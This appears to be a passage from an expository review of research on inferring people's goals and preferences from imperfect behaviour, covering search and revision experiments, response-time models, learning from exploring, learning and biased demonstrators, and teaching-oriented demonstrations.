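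Caplin and colleagues also tried to explain the poor final choices with the noisily rational model from earlier, assuming that students looked at every option but misjudged each value by a random amount. Even with large errors, the fitted model predicted that students would miss the best option in 44% of the hardest rounds, but they missed it in 81%. It also predicted more switches to worse options than the students made. An observer using this model would misread the final choices because it can't account for options the person never considered.

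In a third of rounds, students made no further switch after leaving the $0 option, so those rounds showed no revisions. Paying for provisional choices also gave students less reason to keep searching. They missed the best option in about 44% of rounds on average, compared with 40% when only the final choice counted under the same time limit. However, paying for provisional choices may not be necessary. In a version that paid only for the final choice, students still clicked on options along the way, and they moved to a worse option in 8% of rounds, compared with 10% in the main experiment.

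### Choices that broke a rule the person had endorsed

A choice between dollar amounts has a right answer, so a later choice can be better simply because the person has done more arithmetic. Improvement is harder to judge when the choice is a matter of taste. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) examines choices between lotteries, where people can reasonably differ about how much risk to take.

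The 110 participants, mostly students, first considered some general rules of consistent choice. One rule was that if you pick A from A, B and C, you should also pick A when only A and B are on offer. Participants could endorse each rule by letting it determine a choice for them, or they could make the choice themselves. On average, about 85% endorsed a given rule. They then made 33 lottery choices that the researchers had selected because people often break the rules on them. Endorsing a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who had not broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

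Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and the lotteries they had chosen. Participants could change the lotteries, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. They changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% and left both unchanged in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that the choices people changed had been mistakes, because people knew more when they revised them, with the rule and their own choices in front of them.

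Participants might instead have been trying to please the experimenter. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule, such as picking B from the pair if you picked A from the three. Only about 11% of participants endorsed a given reversed rule, but those who did went through the same revision procedure. The researchers later repeated the study online with 500 people, using one of the more complicated rules, *independence*, under which mixing the same third lottery into two others should not change which of them you prefer.

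| Rule in conflict with the lottery choices | Conflicts | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six reversed rules, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Same pick from a smaller set, laboratory | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Its reverse, laboratory | 42 | 14% | 43% | 38% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
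| Its reverse, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its reverse, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The remaining conflicts ended in some other combination of changes.

In the laboratory, people mostly gave in to reversed rules less often than to real ones, which suggests they were not simply doing what a rule on the screen seemed to require. The gap could be because the people who endorsed reversed rules were unusual, but it also appeared among participants who had endorsed both a rule and its reverse. They changed their lottery choices to fit the real rule in 40% of conflicts and the reversed one in 19%.

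Another possible explanation is that people are simply inconsistent and sometimes answer the same question differently the second time. When two lottery answers conflict under the smaller-set rule, changing either one removes the conflict, so a participant who changed one at random would seem to have corrected a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck could have measured how often people change answers for no particular reason by inviting them to revise choices that already fitted a rule, but they did not. However, random changes would remove conflicts with the reversed rule just as easily, and the actual rates were 78% for the smaller-set rule and 14% for the reversed rule. For the smaller-set rule, the revised choice is probably what people wanted.

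The claim is much weaker for independence. Online, people moved towards the rule and towards its reverse equally often, at 31% each, and the two rates did not reliably differ in the laboratory. Either pressure or carelessness could produce that pattern. Online participants who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their lotteries as to drop independence, whereas above-average scorers did the two about equally often. If anything, this is a reason to be wary of assuming that every move towards a respectable rule corrects a mistake.

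Leaving a conflict in place also doesn't show that the person is happy with it. In a version of the experiment that charged participants $1 to make a choice themselves, they left 33% of conflicts in place at the first opportunity and 65% at the last, which looks like fatigue. But some people may break these rules on purpose. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the view that people regard their own violations as rational, in which case the rule is the wrong standard for judging their choices. A revision is most convincing when the person understood what was wrong, could have left it alone, and would not have made the opposite change just as readily.

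### Why slow choices suggest weak preferences

People tend to take longer to choose between two options that are almost equally attractive. Psychologists often explain this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for one option or the other and chooses when the total reaches a threshold, a for one option or −a for the other. The total drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in value, u, so it tends to take longer to reach a threshold when the difference is small.

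Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, set out the formulas for a simple version:

P(choose the first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

average decision time = (a / u) × tanh(au), or a² when u = 0.

The first formula is the noisily rational model for two options, with β = 2a. The second adds information that the choices don't contain, as a few values for a = 1 show.

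| Difference in value (u) | Chance of choosing the first option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Someone who chooses one option over another ten times out of ten might value it more by 2 units or by 4. The choices would look the same in most cases, but the decisions would take about half as long if the difference were 4.

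When people watch someone choose, they tend to take a slower choice as a sign of a weaker preference. In *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021), 415 participants watched videos of someone choosing between the hidden contents of two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. They rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strong preference). Each extra second lowered the rating by about 2.9 points, so participants rated a 9-second choice about 17 points below a 3-second one. Roughly one participant in ten ignored the time and always gave the maximum rating.

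In a second experiment, the person chose A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9. The choices alone don't show whether the person would prefer B or C. But C took longer to reject, so the person probably likes it more than B, and participants' predictions followed this logic. The chooser in the videos decided after set intervals, so these experiments show what observers infer from hesitation, not whether they are right. As evidence that such inferences can be right, Gates and colleagues cite earlier studies of food, money and risk, which found that people choose faster when their preferences are stronger.

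### Using response times to learn preferences

Li and colleagues turned the relationship into a method for learning what someone likes. Dividing one formula by the other gives

u / a = average choice / average decision time,

where a choice counts as 1 for the first option and −1 for the second. Suppose a person says yes to two snacks ten times each, taking 0.48 seconds on average for one and 0.25 for the other. The method estimates their values as about 2.1 and 4.0. A method that uses only the choices has no basis for ranking them, because both scored ten out of ten.

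To test the method, Li and colleagues used three existing datasets of people choosing between foods, with 42, 31 and 39 participants. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant, then simulated that person answering questions for a fixed amount of time. In all three datasets, the program misidentified the person's favourite option less often when it used both choices and response times than when it used choices alone. Tests on artificial data showed that the gain came mainly from strong preferences. When preferences were weak, response times helped little but did not make the results worse.

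These gains may not carry over fully to real people. The simulated participants followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, and the learning method assumes that same model, so the tests couldn't show what happens when people are slow for some other reason.

More recent work applies the idea to *reward models*, which learn from people's choices to score an AI system's outputs and are used in training the system. *ResponseRank* (2025) aims to train reward models on less data by learning how strong each preference is. Response times may also help when people disagree. Suppose a thousand people each compare the same two answers once and split evenly. They might all be nearly indifferent, or they might form two camps with strong and opposite views. The choices are the same in both cases, but under the model with a = 1, indifferent people would take 1.00 on average, and people with a preference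 of strength 4 in either direction would take 0.25. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) addresses populations in which people want different things.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers a reward model that must adapt to a new kind of person from a few examples of their choices, without further training. It proves that choices alone aren't enough to do this for every such person, and that adding response times removes this limitation. The proof again assumes that people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes.

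### When slowness means something else

In the model, a more careful person has a higher threshold, a. With a = 2 and a clear difference in value of 1, the average decision takes 1.93, nearly twice as long as a hastier person with a = 1 takes when indifferent. Gates and colleagues found that observers allow for this when they know whether the chooser is feeling cautious or careless. A program that compares decision times across people without this information could wrongly infer that the careful person has the weaker preference.

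People can also be slow because they are still searching. In the experiment with the sums of money, students who found a valuable option straight away stopped early, while those who switched most often took the longest. They spent most of their time working out what the options were worth, rather than hesitating between two equally good ones.

It isn't always clear what a person was hesitating about, either. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study, people who changed their lotteries to fit the independence rule made their first click after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule. The faster group may have felt more strongly about the rule, or the slower group may have been confused. People who left the conflict alone took 27 seconds, perhaps because they were sure of their choices or because they wanted to finish.

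Response times also include the time spent reading. Participants in the food experiments needed well under a second on average to take in the options, and Li and colleagues found that ignoring this delay made little difference. Reading two 300-word chatbot answers takes a couple of minutes, which could easily be much longer than the time spent choosing between them. People paid to make such comparisons online may also be doing something else at the same time, a problem that Li and colleagues acknowledge and suggest addressing with eye tracking.

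## When imperfect behaviour identifies a goal that optimal behaviour leaves open

If a diner orders the soup every day for a year, the waiter knows it is their favourite dish, but not whether the stew is a close second or a dish they can't stand. People who always choose the best option show which one it is, but very little about how much they like the others.

The goal is then not fully identifiable, but some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every score in a reward function, or adding 10 to each, doesn't change how the options rank. The rest is more serious, because infinitely many reward functions fit a perfect expert's behaviour, as Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning from a Learner*. One of them scores every outcome zero, so nothing the expert does could be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences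 of irrational agents* that watching a perfect expert in enough different environments would resolve this. For the diner, that would mean taking the soup off the menu to see what they order instead. If the menu never changes, it would help to have seen the diner's first weeks at the restaurant, before they settled on the soup.

### What giving up on an option reveals

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, study this situation with a standard problem called the *multi-armed bandit*. A demonstrator has several options, each with its own average reward between 0 and 1, and doesn't know which average is highest. Each round, the demonstrator picks an option and receives a random reward from it. The demonstrator can only learn about an option by trying it, but trying a worse option means giving up some reward on average. The observer sees every pick but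 none of the rewards, and has to estimate each option's average reward. Guo and colleagues tell the observer the highest average, but not which option it belongs to, because the picks can only reveal differences between options.

They first prove a limit on how accurate any observer can be. If the demonstrator tries a particular worse option n times on average, the observer's average error about its payoff is at least

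(1/16) × min(1, 1/√n).

For n = 4, the limit is 1/32, or about 0.031. For n = 100, it is 1/160, or about 0.006. Making 25 times as many tries therefore lowers the limit by a factor of five. If the demonstrator never tries the option, the limit is 1/16.

The proof covers options whose rewards are either 0 or 1, with averages between 0.25 and 0.75. It holds for any demonstrator and any estimation method, but it is a worst-case result: each such problem has a counterpart, and the observer must err by at least this much on one of the two. The limit would remain even if the observer saw the rewards, because rewards from one option carry no information about another.

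An observer can get close to this limit if the demonstrator gives up on options in the right way. One well-known strategy, *successive elimination*, works like this:

1. Try every remaining option once.
2. Work out the average payoff of each option so far, and a margin of error C = √(2 ln T / k), where T is the total number of rounds and k is the number of times the demonstrator has tried each remaining option.
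3. Drop any option whose average is at least 2C below the leader's.
4. Repeat until one option is left, then stick with it.

The margin shrinks as the tries add up. The demonstrator drops an option as soon as its average is at least 2C behind the leader's, so the true gap is close to 2C, which the observer can work out by counting the tries. With 10,000 rounds, an option that lasts 295 tries is about 0.5 worse than the best, and one that lasts 1,179 tries is about 0.25 worse.

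Returning to an option can also reveal how much worse it is than the best one. Under another common strategy, the demonstrator always picks the option with the highest total of average payoff plus margin of error, which leads them back to options they have rarely tried. When they last switch from a worse option to the best one, the two totals must be almost equal, so the gap in average payoff is roughly the difference between the margins. If they have by then tried the worse option 100 times and the best one 2,500 times, the margins are 0.43 and 0.09, and the gap is about 0.34.

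Guo and colleagues prove that, for both strategies, the observer's error shrinks almost as fast as if the observer had seen every payoff and averaged them.

Not every demonstrator who explores reveals this much. Under a strategy called *explore-then-commit*, the demonstrator picks at random for a fixed number of rounds, perhaps 460 out of 10,000, and then sticks with whichever option has given the best rewards. The record includes many tries of worse options, but the demonstrator would have made the same random picks and stopped exploring on the same round whether those options were slightly worse or terrible. The observer can learn which option did best but not by how much. A discarded attempt is evidence about a goal only if a different goal would have led the person to treat it differently.

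The observer also needs to know which strategy the demonstrator uses. Guo and colleagues show that if a general formula uses only the number of tries, its error never shrinks, however long the record. An observer who knows the strategy but not the exact width of its margins can still tell that one option is twice as far behind the best as another.

Even then, the estimates are least accurate for the worst options, because the demonstrator drops those soonest, and dropping them early shows only that they are bad, not how bad they are.

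All of these demonstrators were programs. In one test, a program searched 20 charging methods for the one that made a battery last longest. The battery lifetimes came from a mixture of laboratory data and physical simulation. The observer's estimates improved as the search went on. People explore more randomly than these programs do, and Guo and colleagues leave open how to interpret such behaviour.

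### Watching an agent improve

Jacq and colleagues imagine Bob, who is French, watching his Japanese friend Alice learn a board game by playing against her grandfather. Nobody can explain the rules to Bob, but he sees Alice's early blunders as well as her later wins. Jacq and colleagues ask whether he could work out the aim of the game well enough to beat both players.

To make this precise, they describe the learner by a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. They assume that the learner turns an old policy into a new one like this:

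new probability of action a ∝ exp(Q(a) / α),

where Q(a) is the total reward that the learner can expect from taking action a now and then carrying on with the old policy, including a small bonus for staying unpredictable. The number α sets how much randomness the learner keeps. Suppose that α = 1 and that after an update, the learner takes three possible moves with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Since ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 and ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69, the first move is worth 1.25 more than the second, and the second 0.69 more than the third. A perfect player who always made the first move would not have revealed either number.

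Jacq and colleagues prove that a learner's two successive policies are enough to recover its reward function, apart from differences that don't affect which policy is best. The observer must know both policies exactly and how the environment responds to each action. In a small simulated grid, the learner's two policies scored −19.7 and 0.72. An observer that recovered the reward from those policies and then planned with it scored 5.68, the best possible score.

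In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 moves from each policy and assumed that the learner improved by the rule above, even when it didn't. The table gives average scores over ten runs.

| How the learner improved | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| By the rule above | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| By a related rule, soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| By Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method | 3.99 | 3.65 |
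| By random steps towards the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than the learner in three of the four cases, which it could not have done by merely copying the learner. In the fourth, Q-learning, its shortfall was small compared with the variation between runs.

Learners also get worse from time to time. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, therefore drop the assumption that each policy is better than the last. They assume only that the learner adjusts its policy in whatever direction seems to raise its reward fastest. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance covered or the effort spent. Then

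change in policy = step size × Σ (weight of feature × direction that increases that feature),

and the observer looks for the weights that best explain the changes. If the learner is already optimal, it has no reason to change, and the observer can't recover the weights this way.

In another simulated grid, this new method recovered the reward from all four kinds of learner that Ramponi and colleagues tried. The earlier method failed with one of them and needed more learning steps with two others. The new method also found a useful reward for a simulated hopping robot, which the earlier method failed to do. But the new method had an easier task there, because it only had to weigh two features the researchers had chosen, while the earlier one had to learn a reward function from scratch.

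Choosing the right features is hard in practice, so Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, let the reward take any form. Their observer estimates the learner's changing policy by pooling attempts made at around the same time. Pooling too few attempts makes the estimate noisy, while pooling too many mixes earlier habits with later ones. They, too, tested the method only in simple simulations, and the observer had to know the learner's step size.

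### When searching looks like wanting

Even an expert has to search for a tumour with an ultrasound probe, moving the probe around, pressing too hard or too lightly, and seeing many useless images before finding a good one. Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking*, recorded ten such searches, in which a person guided a robot arm by hand. The target was a lump of putty about 3 cm long, suspended in a soft container of gel. The person couldn't see it from above and had to rely on the ultrasound screen.

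The standard way to infer a reward from such demonstrations applies the noisily rational model to whole paths, adding up the reward along each one. This method tends to assign a high reward to whatever appears often in the demonstrations. People spend most of a search looking in the wrong places, so the method can assign a high reward to blurred images of empty gel, as if the person had wanted to see them.

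Burke and colleagues instead assume that people generally improve their situation as they go along, so a later image is probably better than an earlier one. If a and b are two images from the same search, with rewards r(a) and r(b), then

P(b came later) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(a) − r(b))).

If one image's reward is 2 higher than another's, it has an 88% chance of being the later of the two. The remaining 12% allows for setbacks, such as the person losing sight of the target and having to find it again.

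The robot then searched by itself, 15 times with each of the two learned rewards. It consistently found the target with the time-based reward. With the standard reward, it failed more often, and when it found the target, the image was usually off-centre. On a scale that Burke and colleagues built from people's comparisons of images, the final images averaged 0.25 with the time-based reward and 0.12 with the standard one.

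They also tried a reward based only on how closely an image resembled the last one in a demonstration, which showed the finished output. This reward agreed somewhat with people's rankings of the images, but the time-based reward agreed better. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a process trace and its end product, although it covers only one task and one target.

The time-based method also had more examples to learn from. The researchers could draw 50,000 pairs of images from ten searches, while the standard method treats each search as a single example. A simulation suggests that the extra examples are only part of the explanation. When simulated agents went straight to a goal, the two methods had similar average scores, 9.5 and 9.6. When the agents had to search first, the time-based method scored 7.4 and the standard one 3.3.

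### Biases that give a goal away

The learners and searchers so far made mistakes because they lacked information. People also make mistakes because of lasting biases, and these mistakes can reveal their goals too. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulate a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two other cars and stays there, whether or not they care about going fast. A short-sighted driver does the same if they care little about speed. If they care a lot, they swing off the road to overtake the car in front, because they don't look far enough ahead to see why that is a bad idea. An observer can therefore learn how much the short-sighted driver cares about speed, but not how much the far-sighted one does.

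Chan and colleagues score an observer by *log loss*, which is −ln of the probability the observer gives to the true goal after seeing the behaviour. Lower is better. The driving task had four possible goals, so an observer who has learned nothing gives each a probability of 25% and has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386.

| How many steps ahead the driver plans | Log loss | Equivalent probability for the true goal |
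|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

To find out how general this is, Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of bias and varied the strength of each. One kind of agent chooses noisily, and another weighs losses and gains unevenly. A third is too optimistic or too pessimistic about the chances of good outcomes, and a fourth misjudges how predictable the world is. A fifth cares only about the best moment of an experience, and the other three are short-sighted in different ways.

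They placed these agents in 20 randomly generated environments. Each had ten situations with two actions in each, and every action led at random to one of two next situations. Three of the situations each carried a reward with four possible values, so there were 4³ = 64 possible goals. The observer knew exactly how each agent was biased and applied Bayes' rule.

After 30 moves, seven of the eight biases gave the observer a better idea of the goal than perfectly rational behaviour did, at least at some strength. The exception was the uneven response to losses and gains. Optimism helped the observer most, followed by a tendency to treat an action's possible outcomes as almost equally likely, and then by a small amount of noise.

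The researchers compared each bias at its most helpful strength, but many strengths made inference worse, especially the extremes. So the result doesn't mean that a typical biased person is easier to understand than a rational one.

A bias helps when it makes behaviour depend more on the goal. In one of the simulated grids, a rational agent always walks past a small reward to reach a larger one. A short-sighted agent heads for the small reward if it is worth anything, so its path reveals whether the small reward has any value. Noise can help for a similar reason. A perfect chooser always takes the better of two options, whether it is better by 1 or by 3. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, a person takes the better option 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. The rate of wrong choices therefore reveals the size of the difference, though estimating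 that rate takes many choices.

Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments, perfectly rational behaviour contains no information about the goal, while a particular kind of irrational behaviour identifies it completely. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, though they didn't test this on anyone.

### When the observer assumes the wrong bias

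These gains depend on the observer knowing the bias. Chan and colleagues also tested an observer that made the usual assumption that every agent is merely noisy. Its conclusions were worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases.

An observer that considers 64 goals equally likely has a log loss of ln 64, or 4.16. If it becomes confident in the wrong goal and gives the true one a probability of 1%, its log loss rises to 4.61, which is worse than if it had seen nothing. The short-sighted agent in the grid can mislead an observer in this way. When the agent takes a small reward nearby because it hasn't noticed the large one further on, an observer that expects only random mistakes infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the large one.

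In many of the simulations, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed the agent's mistakes were random. So did an observer that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. Someone trying to learn from people's mistakes may therefore need only a rough idea of what usually goes wrong, but assuming that mistakes are random may not be enough.

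Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. An observer who believes that people overvalue immediate pleasures might infer instead that the student enjoys writing through the night, and might even delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

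### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, without further assumptions, an observer cannot work out both a person's biases and their goal from behaviour, however much data the observer has. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The simplest such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour that the observer saw.

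Take the shopper who swapped his margarine for butter. The natural explanation is that he had picked up the margarine by mistake, but at least three others fit equally well:

- He wanted to pick up margarine, walk back and swap it for butter, and he did so perfectly.
- He wants nothing at all, and this is simply how he behaves.
- He wants to end up with margarine, and he reliably does the opposite of what would get him what he wants.

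The correction doesn't rule out any of these explanations, because it is also behaviour and each of them accounts for it. Following the shopper for years wouldn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict everything the person will do, so the observer would learn nothing more from watching.

Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it, and find that this measure favours the wrong answers. Given a program that reproduces the shopper's behaviour, it takes very little extra code to add that he wants whatever he does. It also takes very little code to reverse both the goal and the planner in a sensible explanation.

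A realistic explanation needs far more detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include thousands of facts like this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it, and their whole argument depends on using a programming language in which the basic operations are short.

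An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows the problem in practice. Their program tried to learn both the planner and the reward from 8,000 demonstrations by simulated agents in small grids. When it assumed nothing about how competent the agents were, acting on the rewards it inferred earned an average of only 3% of the available reward. Yet for perfectly rational agents, this version correctly predicted 72% of their moves after the researchers rearranged the walls. A version that began by assuming near-perfect planning predicted only 64% of those moves, but acting on its inferred rewards earned 89% of the available reward. One model can therefore be better than another at predicting what someone will do and still be much worse at identifying what they want.

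Starting from the assumption that agents are near-perfect raised the average from 3% to 86% across all the kinds of agent that Shah and colleagues simulated, including short-sighted and overconfident ones. In these simple settings, assuming that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want was enough to rule out the most absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of belief a *normative assumption*. They reason that people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong.

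This argument is consistent with the earlier results. Guo and colleagues told the observer how the demonstrator explores, Jacq and colleagues assumed a rule for how the learner improves, and Chan and colleagues supplied the exact bias. Each study shows that imperfect behaviour can reveal more than perfect behaviour once the observer knows how the person tends to go wrong, but none shows how to learn this by watching the person.

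### Learning the link from labelled examples

If watching isn't enough, an observer could start with cases where the goal is already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on examples of behaviour, each labelled with the reward function behind it. The network learns to infer the reward directly from behaviour, without a model of how people plan. One reason to avoid such a model is that even a tiny error in it can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward when actions can vary continuously, as a robot's movements do. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2023 proof of this by Hong and colleagues.

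Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough examples and a flexible enough network, the method comes as close to the true reward as the behaviour allows. The main condition is that new behaviour must come from the same source as the training examples. They tested the method with simulated robot arms and scored the results by the fraction of the distance to the target that the arm covered, so a score of 1 means the arm reached it exactly.

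In one test, the robot had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal without picking anything up. A robot trained on the rewards the method inferred from these gestures scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true reward. Three methods that imitate the demonstrator scored zero or less.

The method also worked well with demonstrators that were consistently wrong, such as an arm that always reached for the mirror image of its target. Random errors did more damage. This makes sense because an observer can correct for a consistent error after seeing enough labelled examples, whereas noise permanently destroys information. The result also shows how labels avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise. Without labels, an observer can't distinguish an arm that always reaches for the wrong place from one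 whose goal is to reach that place.

Labels also helped in Shah and colleagues' grids, but only modestly. Their program earned 90% of the available reward when it first saw 7,000 examples with known goals, compared with 86% when it just assumed the agents were competent. Schwarzer and colleagues' method did better, coming close to the maximum for every kind of agent.

The method needs many labels, at least for harder tasks. With 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled situations in each, it scored 0.93 on a simple reaching task and 0.78 on picking and placing, even though the demonstrations only circled a wrong position. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations in each, the scores fell to 0.50 and 0.02. When the robot later explored situations that the labels didn't cover, it sometimes earned the inferred reward without reaching the real goal.

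This method therefore replaces an assumption about how people plan with an assumption that the labels are right. The labels are right by construction in a simulation, but with real people, someone has to find out what each person wanted. Asking them may not settle it, because people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions, as Armstrong and Mindermann note. Chan and colleagues warn that if the labels come from researchers' own guesses, any mistake in those guesses would go unnoticed.

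Researchers could instead assign people a goal and record them working towards it, which would make the labels much more reliable. But people may search less patiently, or leave more errors uncorrected, when the goal isn't their own. A network trained on those recordings might therefore misidentify the goals people choose for themselves.

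## Demonstrations made to teach, with and without mistakes

So far, observers have mostly had to learn from people doing their own tasks, but a teacher can choose what to do with the learner in mind. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares someone cooking a chicken for dinner with someone teaching a beginner to cook one. The teacher makes sure the beginner sees them wash their hands after touching the raw meat, because the beginner might not otherwise realise that it matters.

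Good examples also have to rule out other explanations. A teacher could illustrate even numbers with 2, 2 and 2, or with 2, 18 and 202. Someone drawing even numbers at random is equally likely to draw either set, but a learner who sees only 2s would probably think that "even" means the number 2.

### Leaving the efficient path

In a simple example, a person starts at the bottom left of a grid with two rows of three tiles and wants to get to the bottom right. The middle tile in the top row is orange, and the rest are white and harmless. An observer thinks it equally likely that stepping on the orange tile is harmless or that it loses the person 2 points.

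The person can go straight along the bottom in two moves, or go up, across the orange tile and down again in four. Suppose that each extra move costs half a point. The detour then costs 1 point if orange is harmless and 3 points if it isn't. The noisily rational model with β = 1 gives these probabilities:

| Route | Probability if orange is harmless | Probability if orange is harmful | Observer's probability that orange is harmless |
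|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Detour | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The efficient route leaves the observer almost as unsure as before. A teacher who wants the observer to know that orange is harmless should take the detour, even though it wastes a point.

Ho and colleagues turn this into a model of teaching. They start with how someone would behave if they were only doing the task, then use Bayes' rule to work out what an observer would conclude from each path. The teacher picks a path with probability

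P(path | goal, teaching) ∝ P(goal | path)^α,

where α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most informative path. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random. In the grid, a teacher with α = 1 takes the detour 66% of the time and one with α = 5 takes it 97% of the time, compared with 27% for someone who is only trying to reach the corner.

### How people behave when they are teaching

To see whether people teach like this, Ho and colleagues had 59 people move through a grid on a computer with three possible goals, each marked with a symbol. Some participants earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others had to show a partner where the goal was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did.

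One of the goals was up and to the right of the start, so people could go right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first looks, for a while, like heading for another goal in the lower right corner. On trials like this, people who were teaching took the less ambiguous route an average of 1.8 times out of 3, compared with 1.1 for those who weren't. The teachers also swerved more often on the way to the corner goal. The model hadn't predicted this, and Ho and colleagues suggest that they were trying to signal that they meant to go straight there.

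A second experiment, with 58 people, used orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which made eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe. Those who were teaching also knew that someone else would watch them and then apply the lesson to a different grid.

Participants who weren't teaching took efficient routes. Those who were teaching visited a wider variety of colours, stayed on safe coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and went back and forth between safe colours. They returned to an earlier tile an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. The two groups earned about the same number of points, because walking on safe tiles didn't lose them any.

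Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard reward-inference program, which assumed that everyone was just doing the task. Its estimates of what each colour was worth were more accurate when it learned from the people who were teaching. The assumption was wrong for these people, but their extra steps still improved the estimates.

The teaching model explained this back-and-forth, which could look like indecision, better than a model of ordinary planning did, even when the researchers allowed the ordinary planner any amount of randomness. In a later paper on demonstrations that people intend as communication, Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain that a pause, a repetition or an exaggeration can carry a special meaning if both sides know that the demonstrator is trying to convey something. For example, a pause would suggest a weak preference in someone choosing a snack, but a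 teacher may pause to draw attention to part of the demonstration.

### Why an expert performance is not always the best lesson

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes learning from a human as a two-player game. The human and the robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach, without a separate reward for learning or teaching.

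In one version, the human acts first while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which the two make paperclips and staples. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items in any combination, and the robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02 points. A robot that expects this kind of behaviour concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that the human likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 points on the demonstration but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes.

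When θ is below 0.5, making two staples leads to a total of 92 × (1 − θ) points, while making one of each leads to 51. The human therefore does better to make one of each once θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. The same comparison with two paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92, or about 0.554. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that expert behaviour isn't always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects it. When θ is 0.2, however, making two staples is both the expert choice and the best lesson.

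They also ran a simulation in which a robot watched a demonstration of a path through a grid, then collected reward by itself from a random starting point. The expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. A program that chose its path to teach the robot also visited another rewarding area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot inferred the reward more accurately and earned more after watching the teaching program than after watching the expert.

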